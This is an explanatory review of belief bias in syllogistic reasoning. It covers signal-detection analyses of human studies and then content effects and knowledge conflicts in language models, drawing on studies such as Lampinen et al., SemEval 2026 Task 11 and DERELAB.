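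Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, had already concluded from 22 earlier studies that such data were too sparse to tell the competing accounts apart. They used a threshold model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. In this model, two different patterns of reasoning produce the 1983 results for unbelievable conclusions, where people accepted 46 percent of valid arguments and 8 percent of invalid ones. In the first, a person detects 41 percent of valid arguments and no invalid ones, and otherwise guesses "valid" 8 percent of the time. In the second, a person detects 83 percent of invalid arguments and no valid ones, and otherwise guesses "valid" 46 percent of the time.

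Klauer and colleagues ran experiments that also manipulated people's readiness to say yes, and concluded that belief affects both reasoning and this readiness. Their work led to the version of selective processing in which belief acts at two stages.

In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit instead asked people how confident they were in each judgement. Confidence ratings show what would happen if the same person used a different criterion. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate for a very strict criterion. Adding the moderately confident "valid" answers gives the rates for a slightly more lenient one, and so on. A six-point scale yields five pairs of rates, and a graph of the hit rates against the false alarm rates is called a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC.

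The interaction index assumes that a change in readiness adds the same amount to both rates, which makes the ROC a straight line. Signal detection theory predicts a curve. Dube and colleagues found curves, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay along roughly the same curve, with the believable points shifted towards more acceptance of valid and invalid conclusions alike. They concluded that belief changes only the criterion. Nearly all theories of belief bias predict a difference in discriminability, so this result seriously challenged them.

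*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) describes the exchange that followed. Klauer and Kellen replied that a threshold model need not imply a straight ROC. Their revised model fitted the data better and still implied that belief affects both discriminability and readiness. Dube and colleagues answered with simulations indicating that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible. This was a fair reply, because a flexible model can fit both random fluctuations in the data and the process that produced the data, but it did not settle how people judge the arguments.

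d′ may also be unreliable. The 2010 ROCs were lopsided, which suggested that the distribution for valid arguments was wider than the one for invalid arguments. If so, d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes when the criterion changes. In simulations by Heit and Rotello, using d′ led to wrong conclusions only slightly less often than using the interaction index. Decades of experiments without confidence ratings might therefore have been useless for deciding whether belief affects reasoning.

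### The 2018 meta-analysis

Trippas and colleagues suspected that the lopsided curves came from pooling different people's answers. They imagine one strict and one lenient person, both with a d′ of 1. The strict person accepts 31 percent of valid and 7 percent of invalid arguments, and the lenient one 84 and 50 percent. The average rates, 57 and 28 percent, give a d′ of only 0.76. Pooling people of different ability causes another error. If one person has a d′ of 3 and another a d′ of 1, and all their curves have the same spread, the valid curve looks about a third wider than the invalid one after pooling.

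They therefore went back to the individual answers of 993 people in 22 data sets, all with six-point confidence scales. (The number of data sets matches that of Klauer and colleagues by coincidence.) Their *hierarchical* model estimates separate values for each person, each form of syllogism and each study, while assuming that these values cluster around common averages. Estimates for people who gave few answers thus draw on information from everyone else. The model also lets the valid and invalid curves have different spreads. It measures discriminability with d_a, an adjusted distance that equals d′ when the spreads are equal:

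d_a = √2 × (μ_V − μ_I) / √(σ_V² + σ_I²)

Here μ and σ are the centre and standard deviation of a curve, and V and I stand for valid and invalid.

The two curves had nearly the same spread. The ratio was 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones, and equal spreads were well within the margin of error for both. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately ignored differences between people, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21, and equal spreads seemed to be ruled out. This is good evidence that pooling had produced at least part of the earlier lopsidedness. It also means that researchers can use older yes-or-no data, provided they model differences between people and between arguments.

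They checked the result with a different task, in which 125 people saw two, three or four abstract syllogisms at once. On some trials participants had to pick the only valid one, and on others the only invalid one. If the spreads are equal, the two instructions should be equally hard to follow. With two syllogisms, participants were right 64 percent of the time when looking for the valid one and 60 percent when looking for the invalid one. With three, they were right 43 percent of the time under both instructions, and with four, 38 and 34 percent.

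The meta-analysis found no general effect of belief on discriminability. The estimated d_a was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, with 95 percent intervals of 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83. Given the data, a difference of practically zero (less than 0.01) was about seven times more probable than before. This is substantial support for no average effect, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a small one. The 22 data sets are also less varied than their number suggests. All but one came from Trippas and his co-workers or the group around Dube, Heit and Rotello, and all but one used the same 16 forms of syllogism.

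An average can also hide differences between people. Trippas and colleagues reanalysed the largest study, dividing 182 participants by whether they had solved at least one of three cognitive reflection puzzles. The 111 who had solved one had a d′ of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. For the other 71, the figures were 0.49 and 0.55, which are not clearly different. Weighted by group size, the two differences average about 0.26 in favour of unbelievable conclusions, so belief probably did affect how well people reasoned in this study. Trippas and colleagues suggest that more reflective people search for counterexamples when they dislike a conclusion, as mental model theory predicts, and that the others do not.

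Other results also suggest that the effects of belief depend on the person and the task. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that belief affected discriminability for complex syllogisms but not for simple ones. The 2014 fluency study, which compared easy and difficult fonts, gave 76 students 64 syllogisms each. Average discriminability (d_a) was 0.57 for believable conclusions and 0.76 for unbelievable ones, a reliable difference. The criterion, which reflects readiness to say yes, moved much further, from −0.62 to 0.14. So even where belief affects reasoning ability, it can affect readiness to say yes several times more.

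Another way to remove the effect of the criterion is to have people choose which of two syllogisms is valid, because a general readiness to say yes favours neither one. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* found no belief bias in two experiments that used this method. In a third experiment, people could view only one set of premises at a time, and they then judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Whether belief changes the quality of reasoning may therefore depend on minor details of how the arguments appear on the screen.

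### A lower standard or a stronger impression

The finding that belief leaves discriminability mostly unchanged doesn't show what belief does change. One study of arguments from "if" statements about causes and effects concluded that belief shifts the criterion. In *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*, Singmann and Kellen (2014) object that the same acceptance rates would result if the criterion stayed the same and belief made every argument, valid or invalid, seem stronger.

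The constructed example shows why. Suppose the reader's criterion is always at 0 on the scale of argument strength. The curves for unbelievable conclusions are centred at −0.5 and +0.5, and belief moves both curves 1.5 units to the right, to 1 and 2. The reader then accepts 84 percent of invalid and 98 percent of valid arguments with believable conclusions, the same rates as if the curves had stayed in place and the criterion had moved to −1.5. The formula for c gives −1.5 in either case, because it measures only the distance between the criterion and the midpoint of the curves. Researchers get a moving criterion by arbitrarily fixing the centre of the invalid curve at 0 for both kinds of conclusion. Singmann and Kellen add that a moving criterion is implausible, since memory experiments suggest that people rarely adjust their criterion from one item to the next.

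Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to tell whether belief makes arguments seem stronger or shifts the criterion for accepting them. They gave one group of students only believable conclusions and another only unbelievable ones. If belief makes arguments seem stronger, they reasoned, the first group should set its criterion to suit those stronger arguments, and both groups should end up with the same acceptance rates. But belief bias persisted. The 40 students who saw believable conclusions accepted 82 percent of valid and 58 percent of invalid arguments, while the 39 who saw unbelievable ones accepted 75 and 34 percent. The rates were similar for 38 students who saw both kinds. Stephens and colleagues therefore favour a criterion shift, and repeat this conclusion in the journal version, *Belief bias is response bias* (2019).

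The argument assumes that each group sets its criterion to suit the arguments it sees. But all the students first did four abstract practice problems, and they may have kept the standard they formed there or brought one from everyday life. In that case, stronger impressions would produce the same results. The claim that discriminability was equal also depends on the fitted model. The simple formula, applied to the separate groups' average rates, gives a d′ of 0.71 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones.

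Under either explanation, belief raises acceptance of good and bad arguments alike, so which explanation is right matters less for telling a pull towards belief apart from weak reasoning than it does for finding a remedy. Advice to apply the same standard to every argument will do little for someone to whom the believable arguments actually look better.

### Acceptance rates of language models

The experiments in this debate tested people, but the arithmetic applies to anything that answers yes or no. Suppose two language models each accept 69 percent of the conclusions a text supports. The first also accepts 31 percent of unsupported conclusions, and the second only 2 percent. Their d′ values are about 1 and 2.5, respectively. The second model's lower acceptance rate is what one would expect from a strict criterion (c of about 0.8), not from poor reasoning.

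A context-following rate has the same limitation, because it is a hit rate without a false alarm rate. A low rate may mean that the model often fails to identify what the text supports, or that it identifies this well but requires more support before giving an answer that contradicts its prior belief. To tell these apart, a researcher also needs to know how often the model gives the same answer when the text does not support it.

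A language model's next-word probabilities could substitute for confidence ratings. A researcher can record the probability of "yes" and count the answer as an acceptance if that probability exceeds 10 percent, then repeat the count with thresholds of 30 percent, 50 percent, and so on. Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false alarm rate, and these pairs of rates form an ROC curve. These probabilities would not answer Singmann and Kellen's objection, because a model that finds believable conclusions better supported and one that holds them to a lower standard could produce identical numbers.

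Researchers also need to check the probabilities before treating them as confidence. Answers with higher probabilities should be correct more often, and the ranking of arguments should stay the same when the question is reworded, such as by asking for "valid" or "invalid" instead of "yes" or "no". If a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the final word mostly reflects that reasoning, so the share of "yes" answers over many repeated runs is probably a better measure. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, every threshold will give almost the same pair of rates, which again leaves the researcher with effectively a single point.

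## Do language models judge arguments by whether they believe the conclusion?

Language models usually show belief bias when they have to answer immediately. The bias shrinks when they write out their reasoning first, and in one recent test of a strong model on syllogisms it was too small to distinguish from chance. Papers on language models usually call this bias a *content effect*, a broader term for any change in reasoning performance caused by changing a problem's subject matter but not its logical form.

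### The first comparison with people

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) is the founding study. Before its publication in 2024, the researchers added human participants who solved the same problems as the models. The classic problems from psychology appear in online articles and course materials, which a model may have seen in training, so the researchers wrote new ones to the same designs. In the main sample, 625 people from the UK each answered one problem from each of three tasks. The models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5, all weak by today's standards. They could not reason in writing, because the researchers only compared the probabilities that each model gave to the possible answers.

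The easiest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". The choices were "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows, and "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in reality. People and models mostly chose correctly, and content had no statistically reliable effect on the accuracy of either, though accuracy was so high that a small effect would have been hard to detect. The gap in probability between the models' top two answers, a measure of their confidence, was smaller when the correct answer contradicted common knowledge.

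In the second task, judging syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. As in 1983, the main error was accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed. Validity affected the judgments of people and three of the models more when the conclusion was unbelievable. The other two models, Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2, judged largely by content. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla also called nearly all arguments with invented words valid, so some of GPT-3.5's acceptance of invalid arguments for believable conclusions may come from a general tendency to answer "valid".

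The third was the *Wason selection task*, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The task is to choose the cards that could show that the rule is false. The answer is D and 7, because only a card with a D and no 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose D but pick 3 more often than 7, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". It then seems obvious to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

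Lampinen and colleagues used realistic rules (passengers travelling outside the US must have shown a passport), arbitrary rules (cards with a plural word have a positive emotion) and nonsense rules (cards with more bem have less stope). Each answer had to be exactly two cards, so a random guess was right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance, even after the researchers recruited another 360 participants and offered a bonus for the right answer. People did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and the slowest 15 percent beat chance, but only on realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules, although for two of the five models the difference between rule types was only borderline.

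The Wason result is a content effect, but it is not clearly belief bias, because the task has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. The realistic rules may also change the question from whether a rule is true, as with the rule about plural words, to whether any passengers broke it, as with the passport rule.

Lampinen and colleagues also compared individual problems. In the first two tasks, models tended to get the same problems wrong as people did, even among problems of the same kind. The models were also more confident on problems that people answered quickly. Judging by the test statistics, these relationships were reliable but modest. They suggest that people and models respond to some of the same details of wording or difficulty, as well as to whether the content is believable.

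### Larger collections of syllogisms

The founding study gave models a conclusion to judge. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models as Soft Reasoners* (Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi, 2024) instead had models choose among nine options: the eight possible conclusions and "nothing follows". It covered all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, 27 of which have a valid conclusion, and told the models to think step by step. On the valid problems, LLaMA-3 8B, a small open model, chose a correct conclusion 71 percent of the time when the conclusion was believable and 53 percent when it was unbelievable. The version trained to follow instructions scored 78 and 65 percent. The much larger LLaMA-3 70B scored only 5 points lower on unbelievable conclusions than on believable ones, and its instruction-trained version scored 3 points higher.

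LLaMA-3 8B had a much larger weakness in recognising when nothing followed from the premises. It did so less than 1 percent of the time, compared with about 41 percent for people in earlier studies. An old theory of human errors, the *atmosphere* theory, may explain why. According to this theory, people choose a conclusion that resembles the premises in its use of "all", "some" and "no". The theory predicted 83 percent of the model's errors on these problems. Choosing conclusions this way, like the word matching that Ghasemi and colleagues found in people, is a response to the form of the sentences and involves neither logic nor belief. Researchers can easily mistake it for belief bias if their test counts only acceptances of bad arguments.

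Bertolazzi and colleagues then trained LLaMA-3 8B on syllogisms made of invented words. The trained model solved at least 95 percent of every type of problem about real things, and was no less accurate when the conclusion was unbelievable. Showing the model five solved examples in the prompt, instead of training it, reduced the drop in accuracy on unbelievable conclusions but didn't remove it. The trained model's accuracy fell from 99 percent on arguments with two premises to 85 percent on those with four, so it may have learned patterns specific to syllogisms rather than a general method.

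In *Exploring Reasoning Biases in Large Language Models Through Syllogism*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2024) tested models on NeuBAROCO, a collection of problems in English and Japanese developed from a Japanese test for people. They call a problem *incongruent* if any premise or the conclusion contradicts common knowledge, as in "all animals are tomatoes". In the larger part of the collection, which has 790 problems, a model decides whether a conclusion follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. In English, GPT-4 got 76 percent of congruent problems and 62 percent of incongruent problems right, and GPT-3.5 got 56 and 37 percent. GPT-4's results in Japanese were almost the same.

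The 80 multiple-choice problems come with the scores of 440 people, who got 51 percent of the congruent problems right and 60 percent of the incongruent ones. Any belief bias these people had did not make the incongruent problems harder overall. The two groups of problems are not matched pairs, so the incongruent ones may have easier logical forms. If so, a model's lower score on incongruent problems could also partly reflect the forms of those problems. The original 1983 design avoids this by using the same forms with different content.

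To check whether models misread the sentences, Ozeki and colleagues also had GPT-4 translate 90 English problems into logical notation before answering them. It translated 87 correctly but answered only 75 correctly, so most of its errors came from the reasoning that followed.

### How models represent validity and believability

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked inside ten open models for the cause. They first measured how often the models accepted each kind of argument when answering immediately and when reasoning in writing first. The table shows acceptance rates for two of the models, calculated from the reported accuracies.

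| Model and method | Believable, valid | Believable, invalid | Unbelievable, valid | Unbelievable, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | 100% | 33% | 61% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | 99% | 13% | 93% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 97% | 9% | 61% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning first | 95% | 1% | 93% | 0% |

They measure the content effect as the difference in accuracy between problems where logic and belief agree and problems where they conflict. When the models answered immediately, the difference was 35 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 21 for Qwen3-14B. As Rotello and Heit showed for people, such a difference measures how much belief shifts the readiness to say "valid", not the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

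The four rates allow a rough check of both. For Qwen3-14B's immediate answers, the signal detection formulas give a criterion of about −0.3 for believable conclusions and 0.8 for unbelievable ones, a shift in the same direction as in people. But the model discriminates better when the conclusion is believable (d′ of about 3.3) than when it is unbelievable (about 2.2), whereas people on average discriminate about equally well in both cases or slightly better when the conclusion is unbelievable. The exact values are uncertain because several of the rates are close to 0 or 100 percent. The unbelievable problems also have false premises, such as "all canines are cats", and the model may have been rejecting the premises.

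To study the internal causes, the researchers examined the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that its successive layers produce as it processes text. For each layer, they took the average of the activations just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". The difference is a direction that leads from "invalid" to "valid". They found a second direction in the same way by asking the model whether single statements, such as "some dogs are cats", were true or false.

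They then tested whether these directions influence the model's answers by adding them to its activations or subtracting them, a technique called *steering*. In the later layers, steering along the validity direction reversed almost all judgements of validity, and steering along the truth direction did the same for judgements of truth. In some of those layers, each direction also reversed many judgements of the other kind, so a push towards "true" could make the model call an invalid argument valid.

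The validity and truth directions were also similar. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, their similarity ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. As a check, the researchers compared the validity direction with directions for whether a request is harmless and whether one category includes another, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. Across models and prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the validity and truth directions were more similar.

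This is good evidence that the models partly conflate validity with truth, but it doesn't fully explain their behaviour. Reasoning in writing greatly reduced the content effect without reliably changing the similarity of the two directions, so something else must determine how much that similarity affects the final answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified it. Part of the similarity may also come from the answer words, because "valid" and "true" have related meanings in everyday English and the researchers recorded the activations just before the model produced those words.

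They also used steering to reduce the bias, adding 1.5 times the average difference between activations in the validity task and activations in the truth task at a single layer. The content effect fell from 35 to 7 points in Qwen2.5-32B and from 21 to 4 in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent, so the model made nearly as many errors as before, but its errors depended much less on belief. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it would on new problems. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* that steering for syllogisms partly carries over to other kinds of task.

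### A competition to remove the effect

SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made this problem Task 11 for 2026. The training data contained 960 English syllogisms, divided almost equally among the four combinations of validity and believability. In one syllogism, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. The first of four subtasks was to judge the validity of such arguments in English. The others added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

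The organisers calculate the content effect from accuracy on the four kinds of argument. Half of the measure is the average difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable arguments of the same validity. The other half is the average difference between valid and invalid arguments of the same believability, which reflects a preference for one answer regardless of content. A high score is therefore not enough to show belief bias. A system that called every argument valid would score 50 points even if belief had no influence on it.

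Several teams scored 100 percent on the English subtask with no content effect, mostly by making the final judgement without the content. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to replace the terms in each argument with letters, as in "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." An ordinary program then looked up whether the form was valid. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also checked each argument against the 24 valid forms of classical logic.

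Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, instead trained a small language model on more than 20,000 syllogisms, most of them generated by rules and some made of meaningless symbols. The model got perfect scores on the first three subtasks. On the first, ordinary training on these examples was enough, and the team's added penalties for bias made no difference. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also trained a model on arguments with abstract placeholders, and reached 96 percent accuracy.

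Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, had a small model, Qwen3 4B, translate each sentence into logical notation and passed the result to a *theorem prover*, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. This system was 96 percent accurate on their validation problems, with a content effect of 2.3 points. When the same model judged the arguments directly, accuracy was 84 percent and the content effect was 14.7 points. When the model judged the translated formulas in place of the prover, accuracy fell to 79 percent and the content effect rose to 20.2 points. Formal notation alone didn't help, perhaps because the formulas still contained recognisable words.

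Such systems are useful when all that matters is whether a conclusion follows. They don't show that a language model can set its beliefs aside, because most of them either use a program to make the judgement or train the model specially for the task. Replacing the content with letters also wouldn't work for most questions about a document, because the answers depend on what the words mean.

Kartáč and colleagues criticise the competition's ranking, which used the score

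score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

where ln is the natural logarithm and both quantities are in percentage points. The score changes fastest when the content effect is close to zero. The English test had only 191 arguments, about 48 of each kind, so one wrong answer lowers accuracy on its kind by about 2 points and produces a content effect of about 1. This reduces the score from 100 to about 58, although accuracy is still 99.5 percent.

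The measure also adds up differences without regard to their direction, so random errors cannot cancel out. For a system that is equally accurate on all four kinds of argument, Kartáč and colleagues derive an expected content effect of approximately

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN))

where a is the accuracy as a proportion and N the number of arguments of each kind. An unbiased system with 98 percent accuracy should therefore show a content effect of about 2.3 points, enough to bring its score below 50. When they compared the submissions with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a significantly larger content effect. The ranking among the best systems thus says very little about which of them is less biased.

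Kartáč and colleagues also found errors in the data. On the validation problems, 10 of their system's 21 apparent errors came from wrong labels, and most of the rest came from differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic. The test set no longer seemed to contain plainly wrong labels, but 6 of the system's 10 errors on it still depended on which logic one used.

### Resisting new evidence

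In all these tests, the belief comes from training. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests whether models also stick to an answer they have just given. Its problems involve *defeasible* reasoning, in which a conclusion is reasonable until an exception turns up. A conversation might state that deraws normally hum and that Atool is a deraw, then ask whether Atool hums. After the model answers yes, the next message adds a fact that supports or overturns this conclusion and asks the question again. The names are invented, so the model has no beliefs about them from training.

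Sadhu and colleagues define *confirmation bias* as accuracy after supporting evidence minus accuracy after contrary evidence, when the model had just answered yes. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. The problems involved either general rules with exceptions or properties that categories inherit from larger categories. Of 19 comparisons, 17 showed a statistically significant bias, although one of those biases was less than one percentage point. The table shows some of the accuracy gaps.

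| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 points | 30 points |
| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 1 point | 7 points |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8 points | 18 points |

In the first kind of problem, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 3.5 percent of the time when new evidence overturned its earlier answer. Models often interpreted the evidence correctly but kept their original answer. GPT-5-mini correctly identified that contrary evidence weakened the conclusion 95 percent of the time, but answered the main question correctly only 20 percent of the time. The order of these two questions also affected the results. One Gemma model had no measurable bias when the main question came first, but a gap of 26 points when it came second.

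These results may not show that models stick to their earlier answers. A model can be right after supporting evidence by repeating its earlier answer, but after contrary evidence it has to work out that an exception applies. A model that is bad at handling exceptions, or that favours "yes", would show the same gap. Presenting all the facts at once, before the model has given any answer, would help to separate these explanations. Both sides of the conflict are also in the context, so the study doesn't measure how models weigh context against prior beliefs.

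### Does the effect survive in recent models?

The tendency to judge short syllogisms by whether their conclusions are believable has nearly disappeared in at least one strong recent model. Muhamad and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash without their parser, and it judged 98.4 percent of the English arguments correctly, with a content effect of 2.1 points. Kartáč and colleagues' formula predicts a content effect of about 2.0 for an unbiased system with that accuracy, so the result shows no sign of bias. The result is not conclusive, because the same model scored 92 percent in the team's English pilot experiment, with a content effect of 10.6, more than twice what the formula would predict for a test of that size. In two of its errors on the main test, the model also accepted a reasonable-sounding conclusion that didn't follow.

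Some smaller models still show the effect even though they reason before they answer. These include the version of Qwen3 4B that had a content effect of 14.7 points, although part of that figure may reflect a preference for one answer, and GPT-5-mini, which had one of the largest gaps in DERELAB. Extended thinking can reduce the effect, as in Qwen3-32B, where it nearly eliminated the gap.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make few errors on two-premise syllogisms. It is not known whether belief still affects how those models assess long or ambiguous arguments, where even a careful reasoner has to rely on judgement. Tests on which they score near 100 percent cannot be used to find out.

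### Why models resemble people

Any exposure models have had to the psychologists' test problems can't explain much of the resemblance. Lampinen and colleagues found the effect with newly written problems. Published problems also often come with the correct answers, so remembering them should make a model less biased.

A second possibility is that models imitate human errors. People wrote most of the text that models learn from, including a great deal of bad reasoning, and a model that predicts this text well will reproduce some of it. The third is that people and models separately learn the same shortcut because it usually works. Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture, in their study of internal directions, that most valid arguments in training text also have true premises. If so, a model rarely sees a valid argument for something false and has little reason to distinguish validity from truth.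 People also mostly meet arguments about familiar and believable things, so believability is a useful clue for them too.

Several differences between people and models are evidence against the idea that models simply imitate people. In the Wason task, the PaLM 2 models did about as well with some nonsense rules as with realistic ones, whereas people were near chance on nonsense rules. People most often chose the two cards that the rule mentioned. Models made this error less often than people did, and more often chose a card that didn't meet the rule's "if" condition. This evidence is limited because the models' errors looked more human in some cases when the researchers scored the answers differently. A model could also imitate people's preference for believable conclusions without copying all their other habits.

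The shared shortcut seems the better explanation, but the evidence does not rule out imitation. Training on invented words removes the bias, but both explanations predict this, because such training provides correct examples in which believability does not help. A more decisive experiment would be to train a model from scratch on computer-generated text that had no reasoning errors, but in which valid arguments nearly always had true conclusions. If the model still accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions, that would show the bias can arise without imitation of human errors. Lampinen and colleagues recommend experiments like this, in which researchers change the training data and observe which biases emerge.

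## How often do models follow a text that contradicts what they know?

In published studies, models follow a text that contradicts what they know anywhere from about half the time to nearly always. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary of the literature, models in a 2021 study kept their own answer about 47 percent of the time, while models in a 2023 study gave the text's answer about 96 percent of the time. The two studies used differently written texts, different models and different tasks. Later experiments found that each of these differences can greatly change the rate.

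### Swapped names and written evidence

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by using software to replace every mention of a question's answer in a passage with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage.

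The researchers measured the *memorization ratio*, M / (C + M), which is 1 minus the context-following rate. Their main model was T5, which they had trained further to answer questions from passages. The ratio was 29.5 percent for questions from that extra training, but 1.5 percent for new questions whose answers had not appeared in it. A version trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75 percent of the time. An average of 47 percent therefore leaves out most of what the study found. Much of the "memory" was also recent, since T5 had memorised answers from the questions the researchers used to train it.

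The ratio also leaves out the many answers that matched neither source. T5 rarely gave the swapped-in name in more than half of its answers. When the passage gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", T5 answered "the oiled bird". Of 40 such answers that the researchers inspected, 19 appeared nowhere in the passage.

T5 relied more on memory if its training passages had often lacked the answer. Adding name-swapped examples to the training data cut the ratio to below 3 percent. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports similarly low ratios, under 3.6 percent on one set of questions and 8.5 percent on another, for models trained with several passages per question.

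In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that name-swapping made the conflict too easy to detect. They asked a model a question without any document and recorded its answer and explanation. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting it. One passage names Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, and cites a government website and a royal palace there. A second program checked that each passage supported the new answer. They also dropped any question on which the model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, since it evidently had no firm belief.

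The models then chose between their own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain". On questions about people, places and works, ChatGPT kept its own answer 3.7 percent of the time when given two passages that contradicted it, and did not keep it in the other 96 percent of cases. GPT-4 kept its answer 8.9 percent of the time and PaLM 2 15.8 percent. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, Vicuna-7B, a small model, kept its answer 45 percent of the time.

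The best evidence that how a passage is written matters comes from this study. When Xie and colleagues gave the same models name-swapped passages, the models mostly stuck to their own answers. One such passage calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument, which still points to Washington. Leftover clues like this probably explain the result more than clumsy grammar does, because human raters in the 2021 study found 84 percent of the name-swapped passages fluent, compared with 98 percent of the originals.

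The instructions told the models to answer from the passage, so the 96 percent doesn't show that ChatGPT would accept almost any claim. When ChatGPT saw only an irrelevant passage, it chose "uncertain" 72 percent of the time and gave its own answer 10 percent of the time, so it was following those instructions. It had also answered about as many of the original questions wrongly as correctly. Where it was wrong, the opposing passage gave the true answer, so following the passage was an improvement.

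The models changed their answers much less often when they were also given a passage supporting their original answer. With one passage on each side, ChatGPT kept its answer 43 percent of the time and GPT-4 65 percent. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which is debatable because a prior belief is a reasonable tie-breaker between two equally good documents. Stronger evidence of bias is that cutting the opposing passage to a bare answer reduced how often ChatGPT chose that answer from 57 to 19 percent, while cutting the passage for its own answer made almost no difference. The order of the passages had an even larger effect in some models. Llama2-7B kept its own answer 33 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83 percent when it came second.

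### Measuring how far a text moves an answer

A context-following rate counts only the answer that a model finally gives. If a text raises the probability of a false answer from 1 to 45 percent, the rate may not change at all. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore defined two scores that use the probabilities of all the possible answers. The *persuasion score* of a context c for a question q is

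persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) × ln[ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]

Here p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a when the model has read c, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all the contexts in the test. The sum runs over all answers. The score is zero if the context leaves the model's answers exactly at the average, and it grows as they move away. The *susceptibility score* of a question is the average persuasion score of the contexts, weighted by how often each occurs:

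susceptibility(q) = Σ꜀ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Suppose a test asks for the capital of Slovenia after each of five equally common contexts. After four of them, the model is certain of Ljubljana. After the fifth, "The capital of Slovenia is Oz", it gives Ljubljana and Oz 50 percent each. The averages are then 90 percent for Ljubljana and 10 percent for Oz. The persuasion score of the fifth context is

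0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) ≈ 0.51

The other four contexts each score ln(1 / 0.9), or about 0.11. The susceptibility is the average of the five scores, about 0.19. If the model knew Slovenia less well and the fifth context made it certain of Oz, the susceptibility would be 0.50.

The researchers expected models to be less susceptible to context about familiar subjects. If a prompt says Harry Potter hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly they are, a model has good reason to doubt the hug, which it wouldn't have if the prompt said Susie hugged Alia. They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models, using 122 kinds of question about real and invented entities. Pythia-6.9B was reliably less susceptible when the entities were real for 73 of the 122 kinds when asked as open questions, and for 61 when asked as yes-or-no questions. The difference generally grew with model size,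 and the smallest model showed none. Susceptibility also fell as an entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

Persuasion scores are an imperfect measure of whether a model follows a context. Contexts the model followed had reliably higher scores than contexts it didn't follow for only 59 percent of open questions and 34 percent of yes-or-no questions. To save computing time, Du and colleagues also looked only at the first word or word fragment of each answer, so the scores don't distinguish answers that begin the same way.

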